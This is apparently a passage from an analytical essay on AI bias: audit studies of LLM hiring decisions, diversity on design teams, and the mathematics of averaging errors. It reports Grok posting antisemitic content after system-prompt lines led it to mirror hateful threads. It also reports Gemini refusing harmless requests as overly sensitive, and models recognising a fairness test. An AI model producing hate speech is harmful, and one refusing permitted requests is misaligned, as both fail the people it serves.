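In their study, naming the dialect in the prompt often made the side-by-side ratings worse, whereas the older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested showed less bias when race was explicit. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that highly explicit cues produced more bias than subtle ones. Testers evidently cannot assume that one kind of cue will always reveal the most bias.

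### Why résumé studies disagree

The evidence on hiring looks contradictory. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists earlier studies in which models favoured women and minorities and others in which they penalised minority applicants, even though all the researchers showed the models one application at a time.

The studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They made 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. A similar test compared men and women. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

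| | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favouring White names | 1.92, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | none detected | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favouring Black names | 0.18, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none detected | none detected |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the racial pairs. Only the White applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024 pairs, gives the 2.12-point gap in the table. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Several favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B.

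Gao and colleagues think that companies' later training first overcorrected the old prejudice and then moved towards neutrality. This fits OpenAI's models, but only one of the 14 dates from 2023, so the claim of overcorrection depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Favouring women or Black applicants is no better legally, because rejecting a man for his sex is also direct discrimination.

A two-point gap between groups matters more when a model selects a smaller share of people. If it selects 56% of one group and 54% of the other, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.96. If it selects 6% and 4%, the ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

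The form of the question also affects the result. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the hiring decisions, the margin of error ruled out an average racial gap of more than about half a percentage point. Hiring ratings were 0.047 of a point higher for Black names, but this could be due to chance.

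When the four applications in a ranking were identical except for the names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked what the exercise was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models had a hidden preference. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by mixing applications of different quality, which made the models much less likely to mention fairness. In these rankings, the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any group gained from its names.

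Testers can also accidentally make a model look biased. In one part of the study, a change of wording seemed to make the models discriminate against Black applicants, but only because the Black names in that part had been attached to weaker applications. The effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

One model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points, while the five models of Vohra and Ravikiran showed no such gap on average. The amount of context may partly explain the difference. Gao and colleagues gave the models an employer, a job title, a place and a date, but no description of the work. A name might influence a model more when it has so little other information. This is a guess, because neither study varied only the amount of context.

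The latest null result could have missed biases as small as the effects in dispute. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases of known size in their data, they reliably recovered only the larger ones. The result also may not apply to an employer's software, which will have its own instructions and much longer documents. Workday's bias tests, which might have shown how one such product behaves, remain private.

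Employers cannot solve the problem by removing names from résumés. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés without names and found that the models could still infer an applicant's ethnic and cultural background from the text, and were always right when the clues were prominent.

### Google's Gemini and the wrong kind of diversity

In early February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that made pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were outraged by its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by its apparent refusal to produce pictures of White people. On 22 February Google stopped the chatbot from generating any images of people.

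A senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range. The adjustment failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

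The original aim was reasonable, since an image generator that showed only White footballers would have had the opposite fault. Google had faced a similar question over its image search results for "CEO". But a request for a Viking mostly determines the person's ethnicity, unlike a request for a footballer.

Anyone who typed in a few historical subjects would have seen this error. Raghavan does not explain what tests Google ran before the launch, but the developers had evidently thought harder about the risk of showing too few kinds of people than the risk of showing too many. An ethnically diverse team could easily share that priority. A historian, or a colleague who disliked the idea and felt free to try to make it fail, might have been more useful. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later promised staff better launch procedures and more adversarial testing of this kind, according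 to Michigan Public (2024).

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. xAI disabled it that day.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update restored obsolete instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others directed Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When a thread contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to continue in the same vein,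 putting an engaging reply ahead of its usual restrictions.

This is xAI's account, and the company had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, but it is plausible because the behaviour began within hours of the update. The instructions alone could not have produced such posts. The model must already have learned from its training text how antisemites write, and its later training had not made it reliably refuse to imitate them.

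A paired test of the underlying model in June would have been a poor guide to what X users saw on 8 July. Young and Matthews recommend testing each deployed configuration, which for a chatbot would mean retesting whenever its instructions change.

Different designers probably would not have prevented the incident if nobody checked the update. They might have objected to the line about political correctness when it was first written, but that line expressed a deliberate choice about the product's character, and xAI had already retired the instructions before the update restored them. Almost anyone who tried the new version on a few hostile threads, Jewish or not, would probably have reported the problem.

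xAI had also had a warning in May 2025, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. The company blamed an unauthorised change and promised checks to ensure that nobody could alter Grok's prompts without review. After the July posts, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what those checks were and whether tests before either release had shown any sign of trouble.

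## Whether diverse teams notice more harms before release

Almost anyone who tested Grok could have spotted its antisemitism. Prejudice against a dialect, or an illness missing from a care summary, is much easier to overlook. The most common argument for diverse design teams is about these less obvious failures.

### The argument from lived experience

Suppose a bank plans a telephone service that recognises customers by their voices and hangs up after three seconds of silence. One of the engineers has a stammer, and automated phone lines have cut her off many times, so she notices the problem immediately. She raises it at the first meeting, when fixing it only means changing a number in a document. Without her, the bank might have learned of the problem from complaints a year later.

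The argument for diverse teams is that people who have experienced a kind of exclusion recognise it sooner than people who haven't, so a team that includes them is more likely to spot the problem early, when it is easier to fix. But an engineer with that experience might be working on another part of the service at the time. She might also keep quiet because she would rather not discuss something personal, such as her speech, in front of her colleagues, or she might speak up and be overruled.

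The idea comes from feminist standpoint theory, which Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith, Sandra Harding and others developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They adapted Marx's view that workers can see things about an economy that its owners have no need to see. A cleaner, for example, has to know a lot about how her employer lives, but the employer can get by without knowing how the cleaner lives. Standpoint theorists usually add that people have to work for this understanding by thinking through their situation with others who share it, and don't gain it automatically by being women or being poor. The popular argument for diverse teams tends to omit this condition.

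West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) make a related argument about AI in *Discriminating Systems*. They cite Harding on how societies organise themselves by gender, but they focus more on power than on what individuals notice. They argue that discrimination inside AI companies and discrimination by AI products are two versions of one problem, connected by a feedback loop, and that solving either requires dealing with the other. As evidence, they list complaints about the treatment of women or Black staff at companies such as Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Tesla, along with biased products such as Amazon's résumé tool.

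These lists show that both problems exist in the same industry, but not that one causes the other. If all the large companies have mostly White and male research staff, there is no diverse company to compare them with. One example supports part of the argument, because Raji and Buolamwini, who measured the high error rate of Amazon's face-labelling product for darker-skinned women, are both women of colour. But they did not work for Amazon, and according to West and colleagues, the company tried to discredit their research.

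*Discriminating Systems* does not claim that hiring a few women will fix a product. West and her co-authors warn that programmes for "women in tech" tend to benefit White women most, and they acknowledge that, as White women, they do not share the experiences of people of colour. They also argue that a system can reinforce inequality even when it works as its makers intended, in which case spotting errors would not be enough. West later told CNBC, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, that algorithmic discrimination is about "much more than just bias on the part of engineers".

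Some of the engineering literature makes a far stronger claim. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 274 academic and industry sources in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* to collect good practices for developers. They write that a diverse project team "can effectively eliminate bias". Their examples are Google's annual diversity report and similar programmes at Microsoft and Meta. These show that the companies wanted diverse staff, but not that any product became less biased. "Eliminate" is also too strong because no design team could have stopped British police chiefs from lowering a match threshold after the software was in use.

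### What software professionals say

De Souza Santos and colleagues asked 25 people who build AI, across four projects, whether the argument matches their experience. Their examples included the deaf colleague who led a team to rethink its product. One interviewee described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. Others said that teams with both men and women had found design choices that treated men's experience as the norm.

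These examples do not all support the same explanation. One of the four projects was a program that translates sign language in real time. If the deaf colleague worked on that project, he or she knew more about the product's subject than anyone else on the team, and few people would dispute the value of that knowledge. Someone with vitiligo might well have noticed the gap in the dataset, but so might a dermatologist. De Souza Santos and colleagues present the vitiligo example as a benefit of diverse expertise.

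Many of the other statements are opinions about what would happen, not recollections. One interviewee said that an all-White team might have nobody with the sensitivity to notice racial bias. That may be true, but the interviewee was not describing an actual team.

Self-reports are good evidence that something can happen. If a data scientist remembers a colleague pointing out a flaw at a particular meeting, it probably happened. Self-reports are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because people remember the occasions when somebody spoke up. They provide no evidence about the harms that everybody missed. A diverse team that caught two faults and missed ten would report only the two. Independent testers would have to examine the finished products to find the other ten, and would need to do the same for less diverse teams for comparison.

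The interviewees also had reasons to be positive. Their employer had agreed to the research, the researchers knew who they were, and the questions were about how diversity helps to find and reduce bias, which most people regard as a good thing. None reported conflict arising from diversity, although other studies of software teams have found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that some interviewees may have given socially acceptable answers.

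### The experiment with student pairs

A comparison between teams can avoid some of these problems. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 54 software students an exercise about an imaginary bank that wanted an AI system to assess loan applications. They paired the students at random and asked each pair to rate possible features from 1 (very low priority or do not build) to 4 (high priority).

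Three reviewers had agreed beforehand that eight of the features would promote fairness, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. For example, a feature they thought risked discrimination flagged applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and one they thought would promote fairness let the bank consider other evidence when a customer had little credit history. The pairs had about an hour to discuss the list.

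Afterwards the students privately filled in a form about themselves. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both were heterosexual. The table gives the average number of features per pair.

| | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory features rejected (rated 1), out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness-promoting features given top priority (rated 4), out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
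| Total of these two, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Discriminatory features rated 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fairness-promoting features rated 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |

The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected about one more discriminatory feature than the other pairs, as the argument from lived experience predicts. But they gave top priority to fewer of the features that would have helped people. Their combined score was higher by 0.42 out of 16, or less than 3 percentage points.

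The most serious mistake was giving a discriminatory feature top priority, and both kinds of pair made it about equally often. After subtracting the features they rejected or rated in the middle, pairs with an LGBTQ member had an average of 1.46 top-priority discriminatory features, and other pairs had 1.42. Pairs with an LGBTQ member were more likely to reject features that other pairs doubted, but they were no less likely to give discriminatory features top priority.

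Magalhães and colleagues also report that pairs with an LGBTQ member made slightly fewer mistakes overall, 2.15 against 2.29, where a mistake means rejecting a fairness-promoting feature or giving a discriminatory one top priority. These figures do not fit the rest of their results. Each pair rated 16 such features, and every rating was either correct, in the middle or a mistake. Subtracting the correct and middle ratings from 16 leaves 2.23 mistakes for pairs with an LGBTQ member and 2.21 for the others, which is almost no difference.

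The researchers ran no significance test because they considered the sample too small. A rough calculation can be made by treating every rating as independent. If the two kinds of pair were alike, a gap in rejections at least as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and a gap in the combined score at least as large as theirs nearly 60% of the time. Both calculations probably overstate the evidence for a difference, because a pair that rejects one discriminatory feature is likely to reject others too.

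The study's design also makes the result hard to interpret. After the exercise, the researchers decided to divide the pairs by sexual orientation because this produced two groups of similar size. The students' forms also covered gender, race, disability, neurodivergence and social background, and the two groups might have differed in any of these. Pairing students at random does not remove such differences, because nobody can assign a student's sexual orientation at random.

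The comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity either. Pairs of two LGBTQ students counted as diverse, although they were as uniform in this respect as pairs of two heterosexual students. The experiment therefore tested whether having an LGBTQ member made a difference, not whether having a mixed pair did.

The exercise may also have made harms too easy to notice because, as the researchers describe the briefing, pairs were told to lower the priority of any feature they thought unfair or discriminatory. The argument for diverse teams is about people who notice a harm when their manager has asked them about something else.

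The title *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* claims much more than the figures support. The experiment covered one characteristic, involved no software, and produced one result for the claim and one against it. A more accurate title would say that student pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more discriminatory features in a classroom exercise. That result is worth testing again with professionals, a larger sample and a plan fixed in advance.

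### What people choose to work on

Better evidence links people's identity to the problems they choose. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, analysed the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. This is a relative difference, so if 10 in 100 patents by all-male teams had this focus, 13 or 14 in 100 patents by all-female teams would have it.

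*Gender Diversity in AI Research* (Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia, 2019), a study for the British innovation charity Nesta, reports that AI papers with at least one female author were more likely to use terms connected with social questions, such as fairness and health.

Neither study shows that being a woman caused the choice of subject. Women may find it easier to get jobs in some fields than in others, and the field then shapes what they work on. Choosing a subject is also different from finding a fault in a product, though finding a fault can depend on someone choosing to look for it. Companies that sold face-labelling software could have found its failures on darker-skinned women by counting errors, but they had nobody who thought the count worth doing. Buolamwini did the count after software had failed to detect her own face.

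The comparison is limited because researchers and inventors often have some say in what they study, whereas engineers at companies usually work on what a manager assigns. Hiring people with different interests will have less effect if they have no time to pursue those interests.

### Attitudes and the intention to correct bias

Noticing a harm is also different from wanting to act on it. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) studied willingness to act in an online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. They randomly assigned each programmer to read a short text stating either that experts considered programmers partly responsible for preventing bias in AI or that experts considered this a job for other people. The programmers then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further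 harm to marginalized groups".

The researchers also measured how strongly the programmers opposed efforts to make social groups more equal, and split them into two groups at the median. The table shows the average intention to correct bias.

| | Told it was not their job | Told it was partly their job |
|---|---|---|
| More opposed to group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less opposed to group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

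The text made almost no difference to programmers who already favoured equality, but a large difference to the rest. Reading a few paragraphs that said bias was partly their job, rather than not their job, reduced the gap between the two groups by nearly two-thirds, from 1.90 points to 0.68.

Women in the sample were less opposed to equality than men, averaging 2.00 against 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. This gives the case for diverse teams some indirect support, since adding women would on average add people who are more inclined to correct bias. But men and women did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt for bias in AI. Employers could also influence the attitudes of their existing staff directly, by making it part of everybody's job to address bias.

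Román Almánzar and colleagues measured only intentions, in a five-minute survey. Programmers who have just read that experts expect them to fight bias may say they will, then do nothing when the work would delay a release. The experiment also did not test whether anyone could recognise a biased system. A programmer who intends to fight bias may still not know that medical bills understate the needs of patients who get too little care.

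### Nobody can speak for a whole group

One objection to the argument from lived experience is that members of the same group have different experiences. A Black engineer from Rochester, New York, may speak in a way that transcription software handles well, and a wealthy woman may know nothing about claiming benefits as a single mother. It is also unfair to expect one colleague to represent millions of people, especially if that is not part of her job.

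The argument can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only that members of a group be more likely than other people to notice a particular harm, not that anyone represent the group. To see how much this could matter, suppose a team has five people, all from outside the group. If each has a 10% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them notices it (1 − 0.9⁵).

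If a member of the affected group with a 40% chance of noticing the fault replaces one of the five outsiders, the team's chance of noticing it rises to 61% (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.6). Adding about four more outsiders to the original team would raise its chance as much. The new member helps even though she would miss the fault more often than not, so she doesn't need to be a reliable spokesperson for her group.

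The benefit depends on how large her advantage is. If her chance of noticing were 15% instead of 40%, the team's chance would rise only from 41% to 44%. All these percentages are invented, and neither the interviews nor the student experiment provides real ones. The advantage probably varies widely with the type of harm. A deaf person is much more likely than a hearing person to notice that a product depends on sound, but a Black engineer may be no more likely than a White one to notice the fault in a hospital's prediction target.

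Team members' personal experience helps them notice only the harms related to it. A deaf member, for example, may be no help in noticing harms related to dialect. A team of five cannot include someone from every group that a public chatbot serves, let alone every combination of groups.

The advantage should also shrink once a harm becomes well known. Before *Gender Shades*, only someone with a reason to be suspicious would have checked face-labelling software by skin type and sex together. Now anyone can add that check to a list, and a team of White men who run it will find the problem more reliably than a diverse team that doesn't. Lived experience is probably most useful for noticing harms that aren't yet on any list.

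The objection is much stronger against a team that treats its one Black or disabled member as a test. If the engineer from Rochester tries the transcription software and has no trouble, her colleagues may conclude that it works for Black Americans and stop looking. Her presence would then make the team less likely to find the fault. She can make the team more likely to notice faults only if her colleagues don't take her silence as approval.

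### Speaking up in a mixed group

A person who notices a harm still has to mention it, and this may be harder for someone who differs from the rest of the team. West and colleagues cite research showing that women are often penalised at work for advocating diversity. An employee might reasonably expect a similar reaction if she says that a product discriminates.

The proportion of women on a team seems to matter. *Effects of Team Diversity on Individual Performance and Voice* (Contreras, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier field experiments in which women in the minority on their team were less likely than women on mostly female teams to be seen as influential or chosen as spokesperson. Adding one woman to a team of men may therefore bring in her knowledge without giving it much weight.

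Contreras and colleagues ran their own experiment at the London School of Economics (LSE) with 376 master's students in two successive years of a compulsory research methods course. The university put the students into seminars of about 16, and the researchers randomly divided each seminar into teams of about four. The teams spent ten weeks on tasks such as judging which of two analyses of a social problem was more persuasive, then defended their answers in the seminar.

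The make-up of the teams and seminars had no significant effect on course exam marks, but it did affect some later results. Women were more likely to get a distinction in their dissertation when the other teams in their seminar contained more women. In a seminar with two teams of four, one extra woman in the other team raised the chance by about 15 percentage points. The researchers suggest that friendships from the seminars may have helped students later, but they did not test this.

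The effect on speaking up is more relevant to AI design. At the end of the course, students rated from 0 to 10 whether their voice had been heard in group discussions. For students who were not native English speakers, one more woman in a team of four raised the rating by about 0.8. The evidence is modest, since about 60% of students answered the survey and the result just missed the usual standard of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). Most students felt heard anyway, with an average rating of 8.7.

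Nearly 80% of the students on the LSE course were women, so adding a woman to a typical team made it less mixed. The results therefore don't show a benefit of diversity. In *Do diverse teams work better?*, a July 2026 summary for general readers, Contreras, Koehler and colleagues conclude that having more women in the right settings can support inclusion and excellence. That conclusion describes the findings more accurately than the title does. The course had too few mostly male teams to show whether a largely male engineering team would benefit in the same way.

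Other research on mixed groups gives no reason to expect large effects on performance in either direction. *Team diversity and individual performance* (2020) describes another field experiment, which found that diversity had no short-term effect on team performance. People who had worked in teams of mixed nationality did slightly better individually afterwards, but diversity of gender or ability made no such difference. Neither experiment measured whether anyone noticed a harm, and a team with ordinary marks could still be unusually good at noticing harms.

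Mixed teams can also be harder to work in. De Souza Santos and colleagues summarise studies of software teams in which members from different cultures misunderstood one another, particularly before they had established shared ways of working. In research on how race affects programmers working remotely in pairs, some participants felt anxious or uncomfortable even when the work went well. Studies of teams spread across several countries have linked demographic diversity to personal conflict, sometimes without any gain in performance.

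A company that wants to find harms may have to accept some of this friction, since a team that agrees about everything is unlikely to raise many objections. In the student experiment, pairs with an LGBTQ member more often described debating their decisions, while other pairs tended to say they had agreed easily. Both kinds of pair still gave top priority to between one and two discriminatory features.

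## Whether combining different people's work cancels errors

If two engineers are equally biased but make different mistakes, combining their work may cancel some of those mistakes. This statistical argument for diverse teams, unlike the argument from lived experience, does not require some people to be better than others at noticing a harm.

### Why an average can beat the people behind it

Suppose two people guess a number whose true value is 50. One guesses 40 and the other 52. Statisticians usually square errors, which gives large ones more weight, so the two squared errors are 100 and 4, or 52 on average. The average of the guesses is 46, and its squared error is only 16. The difference, 36, is the spread of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from their own average (each is 6 away from 46). The same relationship holds for any set of guesses:

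squared error of the average = average squared individual error − spread of the guesses

Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. The differences from the group's average add up to zero, so the terms that multiply the two differences together cancel when the errors are squared and averaged. The average squared error is therefore the spread of the guesses plus the squared error of the group's average.

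The table keeps the first guess at 40 for three different partners, then changes it to 30.

| Guesses | Average | Average squared individual error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 44 | 42 | 68 | 4 | 64 |
| 40 and 52 | 46 | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| 40 and 56 | 48 | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| 30 and 52 | 41 | 202 | 121 | 81 |

Suppose the true value is 50 and one person guesses 40. If a partner guesses 44, their average is 42, which has a squared error of 64. A partner who guesses 56 is just as far off as one who guesses 44, but in the other direction, so the average is 48 and the squared error falls to 4.

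The last pair has both the largest spread and the largest error. IBM overlooks this on a web page about diversity in AI, which cites the identity as proof that when a group is very diverse, "the error of the crowd is small". That would follow only if the individual errors stayed the same, and a guess that widens the spread usually changes them too. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example in which the spread more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times as large. He found the same mistake in a lecture by Scott Page, a University of Michigan professor who helped to popularise the identity. Page avoids this mistake in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against choosing a group for its diversity alone.

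An average can also be less accurate than the best single guess in the group. The guess of 52, for example, was closer than the average. Averaging is most useful when nobody knows in advance whose guess to trust.

### Errors that both people share

Nobody knows the errors beforehand, so a manager would want to know what to expect over many predictions. Suppose two people have the same bias, b, in the statistician's sense of an average error that doesn't go away however many predictions they make. Their remaining errors are random and have the same variance, s². The correlation between those random errors, r, is 1 if the two people always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average is then (s² + s² + 2rs²) ÷ 4, which gives:

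expected squared error of the average = b² + s²(1 + r) ÷ 2

With b = 0.5 and s² = 1, one person has an expected squared error of 1.25. Two people whose errors correlate at 0.6 reduce it to 1.05, and two whose errors correlate at 0.2 reduce it to 0.85. Adding more people helps less than lowering the correlation. If every pair's errors correlated at 0.6, the expected squared error would stay above 0.85 however many people were added.

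A low correlation can make up for some lack of skill. Suppose the second person's random errors are typically 50% larger than the first person's. At a correlation of 0.2, the pair's expected error is 1.21, slightly better than the first person alone. At 0.6 it is 1.51, which is worse than the first person alone.

The shared bias contributes 0.25 in each of these cases, which seriously limits averaging as a remedy for unequal treatment. If two hiring programs each score women 3 points too low, their average also scores women 3 points too low. Averaging removes a bias against women only to the extent that some programs err in women's favour. A mixed team could therefore build a more accurate system that was no fairer to women.

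### An experiment with about 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, collected evidence on both kinds of error. They asked about 400 engineers, each working alone, to write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers could compare every prediction with a real score because the data came from an international survey of adult skills in which everyone had taken the test. Employers can rarely do this, because their records do not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

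About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting a biased sample |

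In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. The sample disadvantaged women because of how the researchers selected people, not because anyone marked their tests unfairly. The experiment therefore tested one kind of data fault and cannot show how engineers would handle prejudiced records or a badly chosen prediction target.

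The engineers had good reasons to try hard. The task was graded homework for the students. Within each of the four groups, the researchers randomly set a lower or higher accuracy threshold for passing and offered smaller or larger extra credit for exceeding it. Under the plan, freelancers would receive prizes and bonuses for accuracy. The researchers judged every program on a representative population, even if its author had received the biased sample. Companies face the same situation when they train a system on whatever data they have and then use it on everybody.

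The researchers also checked for discrimination by having each program score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex. But a program that ignored sex and marked down a typically female occupation would pass this check. The real test scores helped because they could show whether a program systematically underestimated women, whatever the cause.

### Better data, reminders and technical advice

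Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those who received the representative sample spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the incentives, probably because an extra hour of work improves a program more when the data is good. A company that pays for better data may therefore also get more careful engineering.

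The reminder made programs more accurate, mostly by reducing variance (s²), and left bias (b) much as it was. Engineers who have just read a reminder may check their work more carefully but still not know how to correct a sample that misrepresents women.

The technical paper was supposed to teach engineers how to reduce bias. Those who understood it did so, but most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the paper is weaker evidence than the other results, because the researchers could randomly assign who received the paper but not who understood it. Those who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with.

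### Did women write less biased programs?

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which measures how readily a person links men with careers and women with family. Engineers with low scores for implicit bias did not write less biased programs either.

This counts against the idea that a programmer's prejudices pass straight into the code, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference. The researchers' four-page published summary gives almost no effect sizes or margins of error, so "no evidence" could mean that the difference was close to zero or that the experiment was too small to detect it. The summary refers readers to a longer manuscript, which Cowgill's CV lists as a working paper.

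The sample was large enough to draw some conclusions about women, but far too small to draw many about some minorities. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or roughly 116 people, with about 29 in each of the four groups. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or around 20 people, with about five in each group. Just over half of the engineers were East Asian, 28% were White and 15% were Indian.

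Most of the participants were also early in their careers. The students averaged 1.2 years of work experience and the freelancers 3.9. An engineer who had spent ten years watching hiring systems fail might have been more suspicious of the data. But personal experience had little chance to help in this task, because the researchers had already chosen what to predict and what information to use.

### Did men and women make different mistakes?

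Individual men and women were about equally biased, but prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make the same mistakes about the same people, so averaging two men's predictions left many of those mistakes in place. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results.

The summary describes a mixed pair's information as "uncorrelated", which is hard to take literally. Two people with identical application forms can have very different maths scores, and any program that uses only the forms will misjudge them both. All the engineers' programs must have shared this source of error, so the errors of men and women were probably less correlated rather than uncorrelated. The gain could therefore be quite small. As a made-up example, if the correlation fell from 0.9 for two men to 0.8 for a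 man and a woman, the random part of the squared error would fall by about 5%. The summary does not report the real correlations.

It is also unclear how much of the gain went to the women being scored. The female engineers' programs were apparently no less biased than the men's, so averaging them would have left most of the shared bias in place. The improvement probably came from cancelling errors that affected individual candidates more or less at random. That is still useful, because people may lose jobs through random errors as well as through bias against women.

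### How the press reported the experiment

In its December 2020 report on the experiment, the technology news site VentureBeat said in the headline that Columbia researchers had found "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias". The site later added a note saying it had corrected the headline and text because they misinterpreted the findings, but the original wording is still in the article's web address. According to the corrected article, everyone was more or less equally biased individually.

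The original headline presented a finding about pairs as one about individuals. It also singled out White men, although most of the men in the sample were not White. Assuming the share of women was the same in every ethnic group, White men made up about a fifth of the engineers.

We Count's *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key* takes its title from the replacement headline, which continued "in Reducing Algorithmic Bias". That headline is closer to the research, but still too strong. The quality of the data mattered most, and the benefit of mixing men and women was greater accuracy. The researchers also averaged the predictions of people who worked separately, rather than studying teams.

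### The theorem that diversity beats ability

A better-known mathematical argument concerns groups whose members take turns improving one solution, without averaging. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004 and summarised it as "diversity trumps ability". Page later wrote that this was true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true". According to The College Fix, a conservative news site, universities such as UCLA have cited his work to support diversity requirements for graduation.

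Romaniega gives a small example in which a group is looking for the best of four designs, A to D. Each member can improve on some of them. The table shows where each member ends up from each starting design.

| Starting design | Value | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

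Member 1 is the best on average, but starting from A she gets only as far as B. A second person who thinks exactly as she does would get stuck there too. Member 2 can move the group from B to C, and member 1 can then take it to D. Together they find the best design from every starting point.

Members 2 and 3 have the same individual average, but member 3 cannot help member 1 because he has nothing to offer at the point where she gets stuck. A manager who ranked candidates by their individual results could not tell which of the two to hire. Members 2 and 3 working together reach an average of 0.81, which is higher than member 1's average alone. Romaniega says that a group without her could not beat her, but his own numbers contradict this when performance is measured by average value, as it is in the theorem.

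In their general version, Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees about which solutions are better and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. They also assume that no single member of the pool always finds the best solution, but that somebody in the pool can improve any solution that isn't the best. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently large group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

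Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. The solvers searched for the highest value among 2,000 points in a circle, and each solver was a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. For example, the solver (12, 4, 13) checked the value 12 points ahead, moved there if it was higher, then tried 4 points ahead, and so on until none of its steps led to a higher value. There were 6,840 possible solvers, and ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best.

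### Thompson's critique and the replies

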